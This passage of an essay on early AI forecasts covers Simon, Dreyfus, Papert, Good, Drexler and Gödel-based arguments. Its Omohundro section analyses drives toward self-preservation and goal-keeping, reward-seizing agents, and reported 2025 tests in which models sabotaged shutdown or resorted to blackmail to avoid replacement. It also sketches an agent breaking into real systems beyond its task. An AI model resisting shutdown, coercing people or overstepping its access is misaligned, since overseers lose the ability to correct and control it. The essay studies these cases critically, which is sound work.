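Simon based these predictions on the programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". But he gave no measure of that speed, and the Logic Theorist had produced its first proof only fifteen months earlier. The prediction about psychology also depends on how quickly psychologists change their minds, and a program's success at logic is hardly evidence about that.

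The programs also covered only part of what Simon meant by ill-structured problems. Chess and logic lack a workable procedure for finding the best move or the proof, but they have exact rules and a precise goal. Only the music on his list had a vague goal, like that of a school system. Yet he concluded that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1973 he argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, a premise his earlier conclusion had needed.

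A year after the address, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that reaching their goals in mathematics and music required "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted this against them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for RAND. According to Dreyfus, their chess program was not yet fully debugged at the time, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of a chess expert who had read about the program and laughed at the prediction, because he saw nothing in the program resembling the play of a master.

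### Bellman's objections

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, replied within months in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958). He offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time: "Never make negative predictions."

If people win attention by being optimistic, an optimistic forecast is weak evidence even when it comes from an expert. But this principle is about forecasters rather than machines, so it can't show that any of the four predictions is false.

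Bellman also objected to Simon's statement that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him calling it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully explaining them. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell took him to mean that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They answered that they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

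The dated predictions about chess and mathematics mostly survive this objection, because people can check who is world champion without defining "think". The broader claim does not, because saying that the Logic Theorist "creates" applies the same word to an elementary proof and to Einstein's physics, which makes the difference between them look like one of degree. "Plays chess" can mislead in the same way. Dreyfus pointed out that another philosopher, Michael Scriven, went from "machines now play chess" to claiming that they could already play a good game.

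### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made a more damaging criticism, based on his experience of machine translation. In a 1960 survey he described how researchers had quickly solved many problems and come to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". But these were only the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. He called this the first-step fallacy, in which people treat early success as evidence that the same route will take them to the final goal.

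The error can be large. Suppose that a translation system requires solutions to 100 problems, of which eighty take a week each and twenty take two years each. A team that starts with the easy ones will have solved 80 per cent of the problems after eighty weeks, but it will have done less than 4 per cent of the work, with forty years still to go. Researchers usually do start with the easy problems, so a count of solved problems will tend to overstate their progress.

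By 1964 five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary ten years earlier, called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation.

Bar-Hillel's argument shows that early success isn't enough to support a forecast. The hard problems could still be solved, even soon, since somebody may find a method that solves many of them at once. Recognizing the fallacy also didn't make Bar-Hillel a reliable forecaster of difficulty. In 1959 he passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile machine for reading print was about five years away, and Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that no such machine had arrived.

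### Dreyfus's claim that the rest differs in kind

Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and later disappointment in chess, problem solving and translation. He joked that by the field's definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree was on his way to the moon. Climbing will never get him there, so Dreyfus needed to show that the remaining tasks were different in kind from the ones programs had already done, not just harder.

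Dreyfus began with a chess player's spoken account of choosing a move, which Simon had published. The player first notices that the opponent's rook is undefended and then works through possible moves. Chess programs did the second part, which Dreyfus called "counting out". He argued that people do the first part without checking the pieces one by one, because cues from all over the board draw their attention to the right place.

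Dreyfus made a similar argument about betting on horses. The winner usually depends on things like age, jockey and past performance, but it could also depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every fact that might matter. A program that checks them all will never finish, and one that ignores some will sometimes miss the decisive fact. He thought people avoid this problem by keeping such facts at the edge of awareness until they become relevant.

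From arguments like these he divided intelligent activity into four kinds.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | Could a digital computer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, memory games | Yes |
| Simple formal tasks | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, proofs that a fixed procedure can find | Yes |
| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go, harder proofs | Only to a small extent |
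| Non-formal tasks | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognizing varied and distorted patterns | No |

This was a perceptive account of what the programs of 1965 lacked. They worked through explicit lists and rules, and adding more rules did not give them a person's sense of what matters. But Dreyfus then concluded that "the boundary is near" for digital computers in general, and that further progress on the harder tasks would need an entirely different kind of machine.

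Dreyfus had only about ten years of evidence, so he was extrapolating from first failures much as Simon had extrapolated from first successes. He also treated the limits of one way of programming as limits of the computer. The Dartmouth proposal had already noted that if any machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. Dreyfus accepted that the brain processes information, so he needed a reason why a digital computer could not simulate that processing. Neural networks running on digital computers now weigh a great many cues at once without anyone listing them, which is close to what he said was missing.

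### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, answered in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a memo that is often rude but makes several good arguments. He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two.

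Papert also objected that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution. Dreyfus took difficulties that Newell and Simon had reported in particular programs and declared them obstacles for every possible program. He never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This is probably Papert's strongest objection, since anyone who draws conclusions about all digital computers from those of the 1950s has to answer that question.

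Dreyfus's neglect of quantities also weakened his distinction between checkers and chess. He wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep, whereas in chess the possibilities multiply too fast. Papert put the average at about seven legal moves per turn in checkers and thirty in chess. Seven choices per turn give 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to get through them. A complete search to that depth is impractical in both games, so the difference between them is one of degree.

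Papert had also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". He protested that he had been stating a fact about programs at the time, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if the boundary was "near" but still allowed a machine to play good tournament chess, it might lie beyond most human performance, and that if it was nearer, Dreyfus's way of locating it had just failed.

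The game refuted a claim about amateurs, but it was only another first success, and the world championship took thirty more years. Papert's defence against the charge of stagnation is weaker too. He argued that a mature science works on technical problems whose value outsiders can't see, as a metallurgist may contribute to aviation without building an aeroplane. That is often true, but researchers in a stalled field could make the same argument.

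Papert gave a more useful explanation for slow progress. He distinguished tasks that no finite machine can do from tasks delayed by a lack of theory, money or skilled people. For a mildly intelligent robot, he thought money and people mattered most, because the robot would need far more knowledge than one programmer could give it. Cost was the main obstacle to the print reader that Dreyfus had mocked, since the machine had to read more cheaply than a human typist. Papert wrote that by 1968 buyers could choose from several dozen kinds.

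### Wrong about the date, the direction or the route

None of Simon's four predictions came true by 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but Kasparov's official title was not at stake, and Lee Daniel Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had built the machine specifically to beat him. In 1996 William McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra since the 1930s, though its importance is debatable. The theorems that AI proved in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, are clearly important. On a strict reading, the Robbins and Riemann proofs still meet only half of the requirement to "discover and prove" a theorem, because mathematicians had proposed both statements long before.

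The other two are disputed. It is unclear which critics have to like the music and how much aesthetic value is "considerable". In 1957 Simon already had one judge who found a computer's music interesting, but in 2019 Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* said that nobody listened to such music.

Psychologists came to describe thinking as computation only slowly. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to adopt the idea, was still not running any simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those were spent on debugging and maintenance. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in the late 1970s. Whether "most theories" now count as statements about programs depends on how loosely one reads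 the phrase.

In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Simon replied, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position, "and for the same reasons".

This is hard to defend as a verdict on the dates. Only the chess prediction had clearly come true by then, and it took forty years instead of ten. Simon has a much better case on the direction of progress. He expected computers to keep taking on tasks that seemed to need human thought, and told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program them to do. Dreyfus was right that a computer would not win the chess championship by 1967, but wrong that chess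 and translation would stay largely out of reach of digital computers. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes a recent revival of Dreyfus as a vindicated prophet. That reputation fits his view of the dates but not his view of the direction.

Which error matters more depends on the decision. A company that planned in 1957 to replace its managers by 1967 would have lost its money, even though Simon was right about the direction. A government deciding whether to fund computer science for fifty years would have done better to listen to Simon than to Dreyfus.

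Simon's phrase "for the same reasons" raises a separate problem, because his chess forecast came true in a way that gives little support to his argument for it. He expected computers to win by using the rules of thumb of human masters, but Deep Blue relied on examining enormous numbers of moves. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote one of its programmers, Joe Hoane, as saying, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way". An early hint of this came from logic, where the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard textbook, and a program by Hao Wang that used no rules of thumb then proved all 52 in under five minutes.

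### When a first success is good evidence

Six weeks before Simon's address, the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit. This was also a first step, and it was good evidence that people could reach the moon because engineers could calculate what remained to be done. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres per second, and a spacecraft needs about 11 to get to the moon, so they could work out how much more powerful a rocket they needed. Astronauts landed less than twelve years later. Simon had no such calculation for getting from the rudiments of chess to the world championship.

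Knowing the path also keeps a forecaster from reading too much into a poor start. Dreyfus noticed that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block and doubted that a robot could ever play ping-pong. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program, and knew that different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second.

When nobody can calculate how a field will reach its goal, the next best basis for a forecast is a measured rate of progress, provided the measure is sound. Samuel's checkers program became famous for beating Robert Nealey, a former Connecticut champion billed as one of the country's foremost players. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* uses Chinook, a much stronger checkers program, to analyze the game. Nealey had a draw until he moved his last rear guard and gave away a king, a mistake that no leading player should make.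 A single win over an opponent of uncertain strength is a poor measure of progress. Results against many rated players over several years would have shown both how good the program was and how fast it was improving.

Even a well-measured rate of progress can mislead if the task changes. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter of IBM wrote that three years earlier most experts had not expected his geometry program to exist by then. He added that hardly any would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. Machines were not doing so by 1963. His program had grown out of Minsky's suggestion at Dartmouth that a machine could use a figure to guide its reasoning. A geometry program can use the figure to discard plainly false statements before it tries to prove them, but most of number theory has no figure to use.

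## Describing a machine before anyone can build it

Gelernter had a working program and forecast what its successors would prove. Good had no program, and most of his 1965 paper describes how an ultraintelligent machine would work internally. He spends some forty pages on memory, language and nerve cells, and one paragraph on the intelligence explosion. His description can be right even if his date is wrong. Readers in 2026 can compare it with real AI systems, although the abilities of those systems are still too uneven to meet his definition of ultraintelligence.

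### Good's argument from recall

Good started from what people do well. He estimated that nobody learns more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of 1964 could already store that many. But the computer could not quickly find the right one from a few hints, the way a person recalls a name on seeing a face. He wrote that the "near magic" of human memory lies in recall rather than retention, and that a machine with human methods of recall would be a big step towards ultraintelligence.

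He then argued that recall needs many units working at once, because nerve signals travel too slowly for the brain to search its memories one by one. He also cited evidence from word frequencies. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had explained why a few words are very common and most are rare by supposing that the effort of finding the rth most common word grows roughly as log r. The 10,000th word would then take four times as much effort as the tenth, whereas searching a list in order would take a thousand times as much.

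The slowness of nerves is good evidence about the brain. The argument from word frequencies is weaker, because a search that takes one step at a time can also finish in about log r steps if each step rules out half of what is left. A machine with much faster parts also need not search the way a brain does. Good based his case about machines on a count of associations. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and he thought a machine that did one thing at a time could hardly keep the strength of every pair's association immediately accessible. A phone can now store all of them, but pairs are not enough, because meaning also depends on how words combine in larger groups, and the same vocabulary has about 4.5 trillion groups of three.

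Good needed a further argument, about the efficient use of equipment, to get from parallel working to a neural network. If each word had its own unit, the machine would need about 900 million built-in links, and nearly all of its equipment would be idle at any moment. It would be more efficient to spread each memory over many units and let each unit take part in many memories, as the brain seems to do. At first, Good thought it "just possible" that a machine made of reliable parts could do without so much parallel working, and he assumed a neural network "for definiteness". In his conclusions, however, he wrote that the machine "will need to be ultraparallel". The arguments about recall that come in between make this claim more likely but not certain.

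Good also expected the machine to have a great command of ordinary language, so that a teacher could instruct it quickly and later learn from it. That raised the problem of meaning, which nobody had solved. Programmers could try to invent a language in which every statement has one standard form, but he suspected that this was impossible or would take an ultraintelligent machine. He preferred to let the network learn meanings through reward and punishment, as he thought a child does.

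One of Good's examples shows how a machine might learn meanings from statistics. People who have never seen "ferry" and "fare" together can still tell that the words are related, because "ferry" appears with many of the same words as "bus", and "bus" appears with "fare". A machine could find such groups by counting which words occur together. Good also outlined a calculation that turns each index term and each document into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to see how relevant a term and a document are to each other. Researchers built document searches on a closely related method in the late 1980s, and today's language models also represent words as lists of numbers.

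Good based his account of the brain on a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a word or thought corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for about half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active for perhaps ten seconds after the assembly has tired. Two thoughts are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies, and the subassemblies still active from recent thoughts help determine which assembly fires next. This would explain how somebody can recite hundreds of digits of π with only one assembly for each of the ten digits. The digit 5 can follow several different digits, but the traces of 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, in that order, are enough to call it up. On this theory, the meaning of a statement for a particular person lies in the subassemblies it leaves active and their effect on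 later thoughts. Good also used the theory to explain dreams, flashes of inspiration and fading memories. He proposed all this without new experiments, so its fit with so many familiar facts is weak evidence for it.

### How the design guesses turned out

| Good's guess | What he based it on | AI systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A vast artificial neural network | An argument: it is cheaper to spread memories over many units | Right |
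| Millions of units working in parallel | An argument: the brain recalls quickly despite its slow parts | Right. A hundred graphics chips contain more than a million arithmetic units |
| Great facility with ordinary language | An argument: teacher and machine must instruct each other | Right |
| Meaning learned without a finished theory of semantics | An argument by analogy with a child | Right, though much of the learning comes from predicting text, not from rewards |
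| An ordinary computer and a large information store at its command | An argument: they would add little to the cost | Right. AI systems run programs and search for documents |
| Something like a robot's body, for its education | An argument: a human teacher would find it easier to work with | Mostly wrong. Language models learn mainly from text |
| Miniature radio links between neurons | A whim | Wrong |

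Good suggested that artificial neurons could communicate by radio because each would need thousands of connections, which would be very hard to wire. The problem was real, but he gave no reason to think that radio would solve it. Two neurons would communicate if one had a transmitter and the other a receiver on nearly the same frequency, and a reward would improve the tuning. He assumed that an artificial neuron would be a separate physical object, which also led him to price one at ten dollars. In most AI systems, a neuron is a step in a calculation and a connection is a number in memory, so nobody has to wire them together.

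Good's correct guesses do not all deserve the same credit. Researchers in 1965 had two main approaches to choose from: programs that manipulate symbols, like the Logic Theorist, and networks that learn, like the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. Picking the one that later won is therefore only modest evidence of good method. His guess about meaning is more impressive. He gave reasons for thinking that engineers could build a machine that used language well before linguists had finished a theory of meaning, when it would have been natural to suppose the opposite.

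His arguments about what the machine had to do have lasted better than his analogies with the brain's structure. He acknowledged that a designer has to guess which features of the brain matter to its operation and which are "merely biochemical". He guessed that the thinness of the cortex must be an advantage, because otherwise people would have thicker ones, and he considered testing a network 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across. But the cortex also has to fit inside a skull and get enough blood, constraints that don't apply to a computer.

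Good also thought that money and complexity could make up for a lack of ingenuity. He wrote that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be capable of learning to be ultraintelligent, and that a careless design with 10¹³ might do equally well. Developers have since often spent more on computing where they lacked a better method. The principle was sound, but nothing in the paper supports the factor of ten thousand between the two designs.

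### An equation more speculative than the prose

Some of Good's most doubtful claims are in his mathematics. To show what a quantitative theory of the brain might look like, he estimated how many inhibitory synapses each neuron could have. These are the connections through which one neuron stops another from firing. Let m be the number of them on each neuron, and b the share of the cortex that is active at one time. Good assumed that every pair of neurons is equally likely to have a connection, and that a single inhibitory signal overrides any number of signals to fire. A neuron escapes inhibition only if all m of the neurons that could stop it are quiet, which has a probability of (1 − b)^m. The active share has to be smaller than the share that escapes, so

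b < (1 − b)^m

m < log b / log(1 − b)

For b = 1/15, the formula gives a limit of about 39. The online transcription of the paper prints 52, which could be Good's error or the transcriber's. Checking the original before quoting the figure would show which. Good then noted that the cortex has about 2³² neurons, as many as a single cell would produce by doubling 32 times. He suggested that each neuron might gain one inhibitory synapse per generation, "31 in all". This number is below both limits, but so is every smaller number, so the limit gives little support for 31 in particular.

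The algebra is simple and correct, but its inputs are poorly supported. Good did not explain why b should be 1/15, which is twice his estimate of the share of the cortex that one word occupies. He estimated that share at 1/30 by comparing the brain with a punched-card index in which twenty terms together fill half the available holes. He chose twenty because the game of twenty questions is "reasonably fair", and he admitted that the estimate was not much better than a guess. If b were 1/10, the limit would fall to about 22, which would rule out his figure of 31.

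The assumption that inhibition always overrides stimulation is no safer. Good (1959) had earlier described neurons that fire when stimulation exceeds inhibition by some threshold, so enough stimulation can overcome inhibition. Later research fits that description better. In UC San Diego's *The Brain's Balancing Act*, the neuroscientist Massimo Scanziani describes excitation and inhibition as always coupled in a "tug-of-war". If neither automatically overrides the other, the chance of a neuron firing is no longer (1 − b)^m, and the formula for m does not apply.

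Good warned readers that his assumptions were "provisional and artificial" and that the example, at face value, was "very much more speculative than the subassembly theory as a whole". When he used the thirtieth to work out how many memories can share neurons, he repeated that it was largely a guess. If each memory occupies a random thirtieth of five billion neurons, six memories will share about seven neurons, and seven memories will share less than one. In his conclusions, Good wrote that the brain presumably handles combinations "up to about the sixth or seventh order", but he did not remind readers there that this limit depends on a parlour game.

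Writing the argument as an equation made the weak premises easier to find, but it did not make the argument more reliable. A reader can change b and see how the answer changes, which is much harder to do with the prose about dreams.

### Drexler's exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, had a stricter way of describing machines that nobody could build yet. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized nanotechnology, the idea of making things by controlling matter at the molecular scale. According to McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, Drexler was careful to call this work "exploratory engineering" rather than scientific research. Exploratory engineers design products to find out what future engineers could make, rather than to make them, as ordinary engineers do. Drexler described his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" in a passage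 quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson.

His favourite precedent was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the theory of space rockets around 1900. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler's explanation that people at the time understood the physics of rockets well but lacked the metalworking and experience to build large ones. Tsiolkovsky's equation is

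gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket needs to gain about 9.5 kilometres per second of speed to reach orbit, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, the rocket has to start at about 11 times its final mass. A cautious designer might assume a worse fuel, with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, which raises the ratio to about 24. That is very hard to achieve with a single stage. But if the rocket has two stages and drops the first when it is empty, each stage needs a ratio of just under 5. If the designer can show that ordinary metals are strong enough for this, people can reach orbit, and a better fuel will only make it easier.

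Conservative margins of this kind produce a lower bound. The designer takes a pessimistic value for anything uncertain, checks that the device still works, and concludes that future engineers will be able to do at least that much. One sound design is enough to support this conclusion, even if they build something quite different. But the method can't predict when they will be able to build it. When Senator Al Gore asked what might be possible by 2010, Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. Few early forecasters of machine intelligence separated these two questions so carefully.

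People can disagree about what a design has established even when they can rely on physics. Drexler told Open Philanthropy (2015) that *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, made a more conservative argument than *Engines of Creation*, for a narrower range of materials and products. He also thought that some of his critics had misunderstood him. Open Philanthropy reports his view that building "atom by atom" is an inaccurate popular description, and that his proposal does not include a machine that can make any possible object. A critic may therefore refute the popular version, which is the one most people heard, without refuting the narrower design, and calculations that support the narrower design do not support the popular version.

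### Whether AI has laws to calculate from

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed using the method to study the safety of future AI. They observed that engineers can test or verify only the systems they already have. They wanted to use the mathematical structure of whole classes of machines to work out in advance how those machines would behave. As precedents they cited Turing, who described what computers could and could not do years before anyone built one, and researchers who have designed algorithms for quantum computers that nobody can yet build.

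Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits what it has observed, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so they restricted their argument to versions that need only finite computation. One approximation of AIXI has learned to play Pac-Man.

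In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of agents of this type would seize control of their own inputs to get the maximum reward, like laboratory rats that stop eating because they keep pressing a lever that stimulates their brains. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that relies on people for rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. But these results depend on the agent's design. Hibbard found that an agent can avoid seizing control of its inputs if it has some prior knowledge of its environment and its goal refers to its own model of the world instead of a reward signal.

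Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that they were stretching Drexler's idea, and that these models might never lead to useful designs. The stretch is considerable because gravity and the strength of steel constrain every rocket, while a theorem about reward-maximizing agents constrains only machines that fit its definition, and engineers may build something else. Such a theorem can still be a valuable warning, just as Butler Lampson's 1973 analysis of how programs leak confidential information helped start a line of research in computer security.

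AI has some firm laws. Turing's results about computation apply to every computer, and physics limits how much information a machine of a given size can store or process. An exploratory engineer can use these laws to get useful lower bounds on hardware. The brain also provides a lower bound of a sort, since it shows that matter can produce human intelligence, but it doesn't come with a design. But no equivalent of the rocket equation predicts a neural network's abilities and aims from its plan and training data. Developers have measured how prediction improves with more computing power, but a measured regularity is closer to Moore's law than to a law of physics. They mostly have to train a new network to see what it will do, much as Newell had to with his chess program.

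### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly all advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, gather resources, protect themselves and preserve their goals. He called these tendencies "drives". He imagined a very intelligent machine whose only goal is to win at chess. It will win more games if it improves its own program and gets more computers, fewer if somebody changes its goal, and none if somebody switches it off. So it has a reason to develop all four drives, although no programmer asked for them. The same reasons apply to almost any other goal.

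Armstrong and colleagues judged the argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. Describing one plausible machine that would behave this way, such as the chess player, is enough to support the weaker claim, and exploratory engineering can support conclusions of this kind. One example can't establish the stronger claim that such behaviour is very likely in most advanced systems.

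Omohundro supported the stronger claim with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It implies that others can exploit an agent whose choices do not maximize the expected value of some consistent measure, called its "utility". For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Omohundro expected intelligent machines to notice such weaknesses and turn themselves into consistent maximizers.

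The claim that an inconsistent machine will turn itself into a utility maximizer depends on unstated premises. People are inconsistent too, yet they seldom keep losing money through circular trades for long, so the pressure to reform may be weak outside a very competitive environment. A machine might also avoid rewriting all its aims as one formula because it could lose something it values. And any series of choices maximizes some utility function if the function is complicated enough, so we can predict little about a machine's behavior just from calling it a maximizer. The frightening predictions come from assuming that its goal is simple and that it will sacrifice everything else for a small gain.

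Armstrong and colleagues also used people as a test case. Many people show little interest in improving their reasoning, and some turn down money and power. If machines can have any motive that a person can have, some machines might do the same. A defender of Omohundro can reply that these people are giving up a means to get something they value more, such as leisure, and that short lives and tiring work make self-improvement less worthwhile for them than for a machine. This reply is fair, but it implies that the strength of a drive depends on what else the agent wants and what it must give up to follow the drive, and Omohundro's general argument doesn't establish either.

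By 2025 researchers could test the question on working systems. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown to keep working, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Others complied, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. In another 2025 test, Anthropic put sixteen models in charge of email at a fictional company. Many resorted to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them, though the testers had deliberately left them few other ways to prevent it.

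These results support the weaker claim, since nobody had programmed the models to resist. They count against any version in which every capable system must resist. They are poor evidence for Omohundro's explanation, because the models had learned from human writing, which has many characters who fight for survival and machines that refuse to be switched off. A model could be imitating those stories without reasoning that survival serves its goal.

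One drive could also appear without the others. Suppose a model is assigned to break into a practice network, and it breaks into a real company's computers because this is the quickest way to finish. It has overstepped its limits for the sake of an assigned goal, as Omohundro feared, but it might still let people switch it off or give it a different goal. To test his full claim, researchers have to look for each drive separately.

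## Theorems used as forecasts

Omohundro used a theorem about consistent choices to forecast how machines would behave. Sceptics have more often used theorems to forecast what machines will never do. Later evidence can't overturn a sound theorem, but a forecast based on one also needs someone to show that real machines and real people match the theorem's mathematical objects. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translated a range of sceptical arguments into the language of computation theory. Even those he could state precisely were far from being proved.

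### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of fixed rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has some statements that nobody can prove or disprove within it. For each system he showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A proof of G would make the system inconsistent, so a consistent system has no proof of G, which means that G is true.

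In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine, however complicated, will ever match a mind. He reasoned that a computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so there is a statement G that it cannot prove, but a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.

But to see that G is true, the person has to know that the machine's rules are consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if they are consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. In 1960 the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised this objection to an earlier version of the argument. A mathematician may have good reason to trust a short list of axioms, but nobody could inspect a program of a billion digits and be sure that it is consistent. Lucas also had to assume that human reasoning is consistent, which is at least as doubtful.

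Turing had answered this kind of argument eleven years before Lucas published it. He preferred to use a theorem of his own because it deals directly with machines. For any digital computer with unlimited storage that answers yes or no, one can describe a second machine, related to the first in a fairly simple way. If the first machine is asked whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to any question, it will answer wrongly or never reply. Turing accepted this limit but pointed out that people had merely asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits.

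Turing did not dismiss the feeling of superiority that comes from finding a question a machine answers wrongly. But he argued that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in it, and that it shows superiority over only that one machine, since another may answer the question correctly.

The theorem also has little bearing on Turing's forecast about a five-minute conversation. To apply it, the questioner would have to type a description of the second machine. If the description ran to a billion digits, the amount of storage Turing allowed, typing it at ten digits a second would take about three years. A human contestant would also be no better able to answer the question.

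The physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument and accepted what it requires. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose allowed that thinking may be some kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. This is a claim about the physics of the brain, so it would need experimental support. The argument is still used, and *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists Lucas and Penrose among the challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

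Jobst Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call artificial general intelligence "mathematically impossible" on different grounds. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. Turing had answered a similar objection, that a machine which moves in distinct steps cannot mimic a continuous nervous system. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer for π, but it could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Even if nobody can model a particular person exactly, a machine may still do what people do, or do it better.

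### What *Perceptrons* proved

A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Correct output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
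| 1 and 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

The two middle rows imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last row. Therefore no weights satisfy every row, and training cannot find any that do.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their perceptrons had a layer of fixed detectors, each taking input from part of an image, followed by one layer of adjustable weights. They proved that a perceptron can determine whether the number of black points is odd, which for two points is XOR, only if at least one detector takes input from every point. They also proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of points, no perceptron can determine whether a figure is in one piece once the image is large enough. Both theorems still hold, and neither depends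 on an unproved assumption.

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the work to networks with several trained layers would be "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem. They followed Turing's rule of separating proofs from guesses, but many people remember the book as a proof that neural networks could not work.

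A second layer is enough for XOR. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5, and another outputs 1 if it is above 1.5. The first detects that at least one input is 1, and the second that both are, so a final unit that subtracts the second from the first computes XOR. Researchers in 1969 knew that layered networks could represent such functions, but they had no good way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. In 2012 a many-layered network easily beat rival methods at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and today's language models also have many layers.

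Guerzhoy notes that one can read Minsky and Papert more broadly, as claiming that even layered networks could not handle complex functions at the sizes then available. That claim was reasonable given the computers of 1969, but it depended on the available computing power, which changes. Papert had criticized Dreyfus a year earlier for treating the failure of one method as evidence against every other, and the judgement about layered networks was a more careful version of the same mistake.

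### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

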